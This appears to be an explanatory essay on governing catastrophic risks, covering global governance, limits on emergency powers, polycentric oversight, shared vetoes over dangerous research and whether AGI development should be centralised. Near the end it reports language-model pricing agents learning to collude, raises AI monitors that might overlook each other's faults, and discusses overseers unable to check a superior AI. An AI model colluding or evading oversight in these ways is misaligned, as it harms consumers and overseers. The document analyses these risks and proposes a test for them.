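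His later work on dangerous inventions considers more specific remedies. The Next Web (2019) lists four: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. The first two are unlikely to be enough. A country that gave up research would lose its benefits while others carried on. If a hundred people would use a weapon that can end civilisation, persuading half of them not to would still leave fifty who would.

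*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* says that people would need both preventive policing, to stop individuals and small groups before they acted, and global governance, to restrain states. They would need both because a world government with ordinary police might miss five people making a virus, and a state with perfect police could still start a nuclear war.

Bostrom describes an extreme form of preventive policing in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of forbidden work. He says the danger is a reason to support stronger surveillance, but that other reasons may outweigh it. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

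Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, make the broader case that global institutions could permanently lower the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse if states accepted their authority to settle disputes. The philosopher Toby Ord puts that risk at one in six this century. If it never fell, the chance over a thousand years would be 84%, so humanity can expect a long future only if something lowers the risk permanently. If states accepted the institutions' authority, war between great powers would become less likely, and governments would have less reason to rush dangerous weapons programmes. Governments would also find it easier to cooperate in a pandemic, when they now hoard vaccines and protective equipment.

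These mechanisms are plausible, but Jebari and Adler say the size of the reduction is hard to predict. They also treat a voluntary union of states and a world state with a monopoly on force as quite similar for reducing extinction risk, though the two differ greatly in their risk of permanent tyranny.

Suppose a divided world has a 0.5% chance of an irreversible catastrophe each year, and a world authority would cut this to 0.1% but add a 0.2% yearly chance of permanent tyranny. The chance of either within a century would fall from 39% to 26%. But if the authority added a 0.5% yearly chance of tyranny instead, the total would rise to 45%. Nobody knows the real figures, so the design of the authority matters as much as the size of the dangers it prevents.

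### When the protector is the danger

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, ask how researchers who study human extinction can stop anyone from using their work to justify dangerous actions. They criticise the field's most influential approach, which they trace to Bostrom's early papers, for treating the avoidance of existential catastrophe as an overwhelming duty that may call for exceptional measures.

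Cremer and Kemp mention a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a billion would then be worth ten million lives on average. They worry that a government could use this calculation to defend almost any cruelty. Nobody could check whether it had really reduced the risk by so little. They want more democratic decisions about how to reduce such risks, partly because the people who now study them are a small and unrepresentative group.

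A defence can also be dangerous. Jebari and Adler cite the astronomer Carl Sagan's warning that a system for deflecting asteroids might increase the risk of extinction if the world had no institutions that countries trusted. Someone could use the same system to push an asteroid towards the Earth. An asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years. If the yearly chance of somebody misusing the system were one in 100,000, misuse would cause about five impacts for each one the system prevented.

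*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* uses the Roman Republic's dictatorship as an example of limited emergency power. In a crisis the Romans could appoint a dictator with full authority, but for six months at most, and only to preserve the existing constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, defeated the enemy within sixteen days and resigned at once. In 82 BC, however, Sulla became dictator with no time limit after his army captured Rome, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life. The limits had worked while other Romans were strong enough to punish a dictator who ignored them.

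An authority can also outgrow its limits without a coup. A world agency that regulates dangerous pathogens might do so well that governments ask it to take over food safety too. During an epidemic, it might close borders without permission, and governments might approve afterwards because the closures worked. It could then claim control of more and more ordinary biology, since nobody can say exactly where the dangerous part begins. *Cognitive Comparability* suggests a different remedy for each kind of expansion: a constitution that is hard to change, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body that decides what the agency may control.

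The European Union has a weak version of the last remedy. The European Commission has to review a proposed law if national parliaments with a third of the votes object that the matter should be left to individual countries. Parliaments first reached that threshold in 2012, over a proposed law on the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew the proposal. But the Commission was free to keep it despite the objections, and said it withdrew it because the law lacked support among governments.

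An expiry date is another common safeguard, and it is stronger if renewal requires the consent of somebody who doesn't hold the power. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president, who holds the emergency powers, renews them. Presidents have renewed the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than forty times.

These safeguards would be hardest to apply to an AI far more capable than the people overseeing it. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can question its head, check whether prices are stable and appoint someone else. The overseers of such an AI might be unable to follow its reasons, judge its results or enforce a penalty. *Cognitive Comparability* points out that these checks would fail together, because they all rely on the overseers' ability to evaluate the AI independently.

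### Overlapping authorities

Polycentric governance is a way to coordinate without putting one body in charge. In 1961 the political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, studied American metropolitan areas. Many had dozens of overlapping towns, school districts and water authorities. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wanted one government for each area. Ostrom and his colleagues argued that separate authorities could work as a system if they made contracts, competed and took their disputes to courts or higher levels of government.

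This approach lets people do each job on a suitable scale. A suburb can patrol its own streets but share a crime laboratory with its neighbours. In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife, compared small police departments around Indianapolis with the city's large one. People in the small towns generally received better service than people in similar neighbourhoods served by the city police.

She later studied why some communities manage shared resources successfully. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who had fought over the best places to fish. They agreed on a list of sites, drew lots for their starting places each September, and moved to the next site every day so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers did not need to pay inspectors, because anyone with a good site that day had a reason to guard it and would notice and complain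 if someone else took it.

Mutual monitoring can work between countries too. Since the early 1990s, Argentina and Brazil have had a joint agency that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian nuclear sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects these sites. Each country has a strong reason to inspect its neighbour carefully, and having two agencies check the same sites makes it harder to hide material by deceiving or bribing one of them.

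Local rules can also be useful against global dangers. A hospital and a vaccine factory need different safety procedures, and their staff probably know best how to write them, provided that both meet a common minimum standard.

Some features of successful local systems are harder to use on a global scale. In many of the communities Ostrom studied, the penalty for a first offence was small and rose for repeat offences. That makes sense for overfishing, but the first release of an extremely dangerous virus might itself be catastrophic.

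Reputation has similar limits. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) notes that cooperation evolves when partners meet repeatedly, can identify one another, and can punish cheats before much damage builds up. The fishers of Alanya met these conditions, but a doomsday cult doesn't care about its reputation, and an AI system may act anonymously or through a company that hides its owner.

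In 2009 Elinor Ostrom argued that cities, firms and regions could start reducing emissions themselves and should not wait for a global treaty on climate change. That is good advice for a harm that builds up from many small contributions. If 95 of 100 equally polluting countries halve their emissions, the total falls by nearly half even if the other five do nothing. But a ban by 95 countries on an experiment that could kill everyone would not stop the other five from carrying it out.

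### Matching the rule to the damage

One response is to give several authorities a shared veto over a short list of acts, without any of them ruling the world. Jebari and Adler describe such a proposal by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. He thinks states could escape the danger of nuclear war without a world state if they put their most destructive weapons under controls that require several separate authorities to agree.

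The veto would cover acts that could do irreversible harm to people who had no say in them. States, towns and companies would remain free to try things that others could observe and reverse. Independent bodies would watch whoever enforced the veto.

A dangerous pathogen experiment clearly belongs under the veto. In 2011, teams in the Netherlands and Wisconsin reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. More than half of the people known to have caught the natural virus had died. The researchers voluntarily paused such work for about a year from January 2012, and the US government suspended funding for it from 2014 to 2017. Neither decision bound laboratories elsewhere that had their own funding.

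Under a shared veto, a laboratory might need the consent of seven of nine reviewers chosen by different countries. They would judge the proposal before hearing one another's opinions. They could also require a safer method, such as studying a part of the virus that cannot cause infection. Some refusals would delay useful research, and in a pandemic that delay could kill people. The veto should therefore cover specific experiments, not vaccine research in general.

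A similar arrangement exists for smallpox. The World Health Organization authorises only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, to keep the live virus. One of its committees reviews research proposals, and its teams inspect both sites.

The history of smallpox also shows why those who are trusted to keep a dangerous material need oversight. The Soviet Union was one of the two official keepers of the virus and had ratified a treaty that banned biological weapons, but the treaty had no system of inspections. According to Jebari and Adler, the Soviet Union had a secret programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed infected meat for more than a decade.

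Overseeing the enforcer also requires a rule for when to suspend it. Suppose three independent watchdogs can suspend a world biosafety agency. Each has a 10% chance of failing to act when the agency abuses its power, and a 10% chance of acting when the agency has done nothing wrong.

| Needed to suspend the agency | Wrongful suspension | Abuse goes unstopped |
|---|---|---|
| Any one watchdog | 27% | 0.1% |
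| Two of the three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

Requiring two watchdogs to agree before the agency is suspended is a reasonable compromise if suspending it wrongly is about as bad as failing to suspend it when needed. The watchdogs also need separate funding and staff, or the agency could capture all of them at once. The agency would be easier to suspend if it had inspectors but no army and relied on states to enforce its decisions.

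An ordinary policy reform needs much less protection. In 2020 Oregon's voters decriminalized possession of small amounts of hard drugs. Public drug use and overdose deaths became political issues, and in 2024 the legislature made possession a crime again. Researchers disagree about whether the reform increased deaths, because fentanyl, a very strong opioid, was spreading through the state at the same time. But other states could see the results before trying the reform themselves, and Oregon could reverse it. If every state had needed to agree first, the reform would not have been tried and nobody could have learned from it.

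A reform is reversible if society can recover from it and choose again, even if it causes deaths that no later law can undo. A law that cancels elections or abolishes the courts should face a high barrier even if it injures nobody, because it removes the means of reversing it. Many constitutions already require more than a simple majority for such changes.

### One AI project or several?

Advanced AI is harder to classify, because nobody knows when an ordinary product will become capable of irreversible harm. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider a proposal for strong central control, in which the United States would either merge the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or close all but the leading one. AGI means AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

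A merger would reduce racing between American companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also remove some useful pressure, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation might reduce harmful racing while preserving this pressure.

The effect on racing with China is less clear. Suppose American companies are twelve months ahead, and pooling their computers brings AGI forward by six months. The lead grows to eighteen months, so the merged project has more time to work on safety at the most dangerous point. But if China responds with its own merger and gains eight months, the lead shrinks to ten. Bureaucracy could also slow the American project, and a government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might find it politically hard to pause.

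A single project could improve security because defenders would have fewer systems to protect and more money for each. But it would also be a more tempting target, and a big project might have more people who could leak its secrets. Three companies with 100 employees each, for example, have fewer staff to vet in total than one national project with 1,000.

In an online discussion of the proposal *Should there be just one western AGI project*, a reader objected that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one. The reply was that each project needs only to be secure enough, and that the American government could probably protect two to five projects to a high standard. This is reassuring only if the government does protect every project, because one stolen copy of a project's AI might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

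Hadshar and Davidson worry most about concentrated power. A single project would have no domestic rivals with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems than competing companies, which would lose customers if they held theirs back, so the rest of society would have less access to them. It would probably work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could. Laws could require it to share its systems and submit to oversight, but a powerful project might persuade or force the government to repeal them.

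They conclude that nobody should be confident either way, but guess that a merger would do more harm than good because of the power it would concentrate. This judgement depends partly on their estimate that the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals is less than 10%, which is lower than many people's estimates. If a merger cut that risk by a tenth but added three percentage points of risk from tyranny, someone who starts from 10% would expect it to remove one point of risk and add three, making things worse overall. Someone who starts from 50% would expect it to remove five points, which outweighs the three it adds.

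Other readers thought a merger mattered most because it might slow AI down and give researchers more time. They argued about whether central funding had slowed nuclear fusion by putting most of the money into one kind of reactor, or whether fusion was simply difficult. One author replied that indiscriminate bureaucracy would also make the project worse at safety.

Hadshar and Davidson's middle course resembles the shared veto. Several companies would continue to build and sell AI, but they would need a central body's approval to train significantly more capable systems. One reader objected that this was still centralisation. Hadshar and Davidson replied that they were worried about one project having sole control of the technology, which an approval body would not have.

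An organisation that can only refuse permission is less dangerous than one that owns the most powerful AI in the world. But a president who controlled the approval body could refuse permission to every company except a loyal one. The approval body would therefore need members whom no single leader could appoint or dismiss, and a separate organisation to review its decisions.

No American approval body could bind China, so the authors thought the case for merging American and Chinese projects was stronger than for merging American projects with each other, though they considered an agreement very unlikely. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores joint development by several governments, but presents the research as unfinished. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government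 without anyone planning it, so the project's supervisors would need their powers before then.

### Are many AI systems harder to govern than one?

Even a good approval body would leave many AI systems acting in the same world. Trivedi and colleagues discuss the objection that such systems can race to the bottom, collude or deadlock, and that a single well-designed system would be easier to make safe.

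They accept that systems with many actors fail in these ways and that decentralisation alone guarantees nothing. But they say the objection compares an ideal single system with a badly understood group. Companies, governments and other people will change their behaviour in response to any system that people release.

In a hypothetical case, three booking services use AI systems that reserve more restaurant tables than their users need. Restaurants respond by overbooking, so some tables stay empty while people who want to eat out cannot find a place. Each system does its job well, but the result is bad for nearly everyone. A single booking system might stop the extra reservations, but if its instructions were slightly wrong, every restaurant would have the same problem and there would be no other system to use.

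Trivedi and colleagues compare this protection to the resilience of the internet, immune systems and ecosystems. The comparison works for restaurant bookings, where diners and owners can recover from a bad evening and switch to another service, but it is weaker for a system that could design a lethal pathogen. Their reply is also weaker against a true singleton, which could forbid harmful responses by others, though people would then depend on its goals being right.

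Their argument is stronger when they reject the idea that competition alone will make AI systems cooperate. In one study they cite, pricing systems built on language models learned to keep prices above the competitive level without being told to. AI systems meant to police one another might similarly learn to overlook one another's faults.

Testing each system alone would not reveal this. Trivedi and colleagues recommend tests in which the system and the other participants adapt to each other. For example, a regulator could put several companies' AI systems in a simulated market, reward some of the systems for reporting rule-breaking, and see whether they still report it after learning that staying silent is more profitable.
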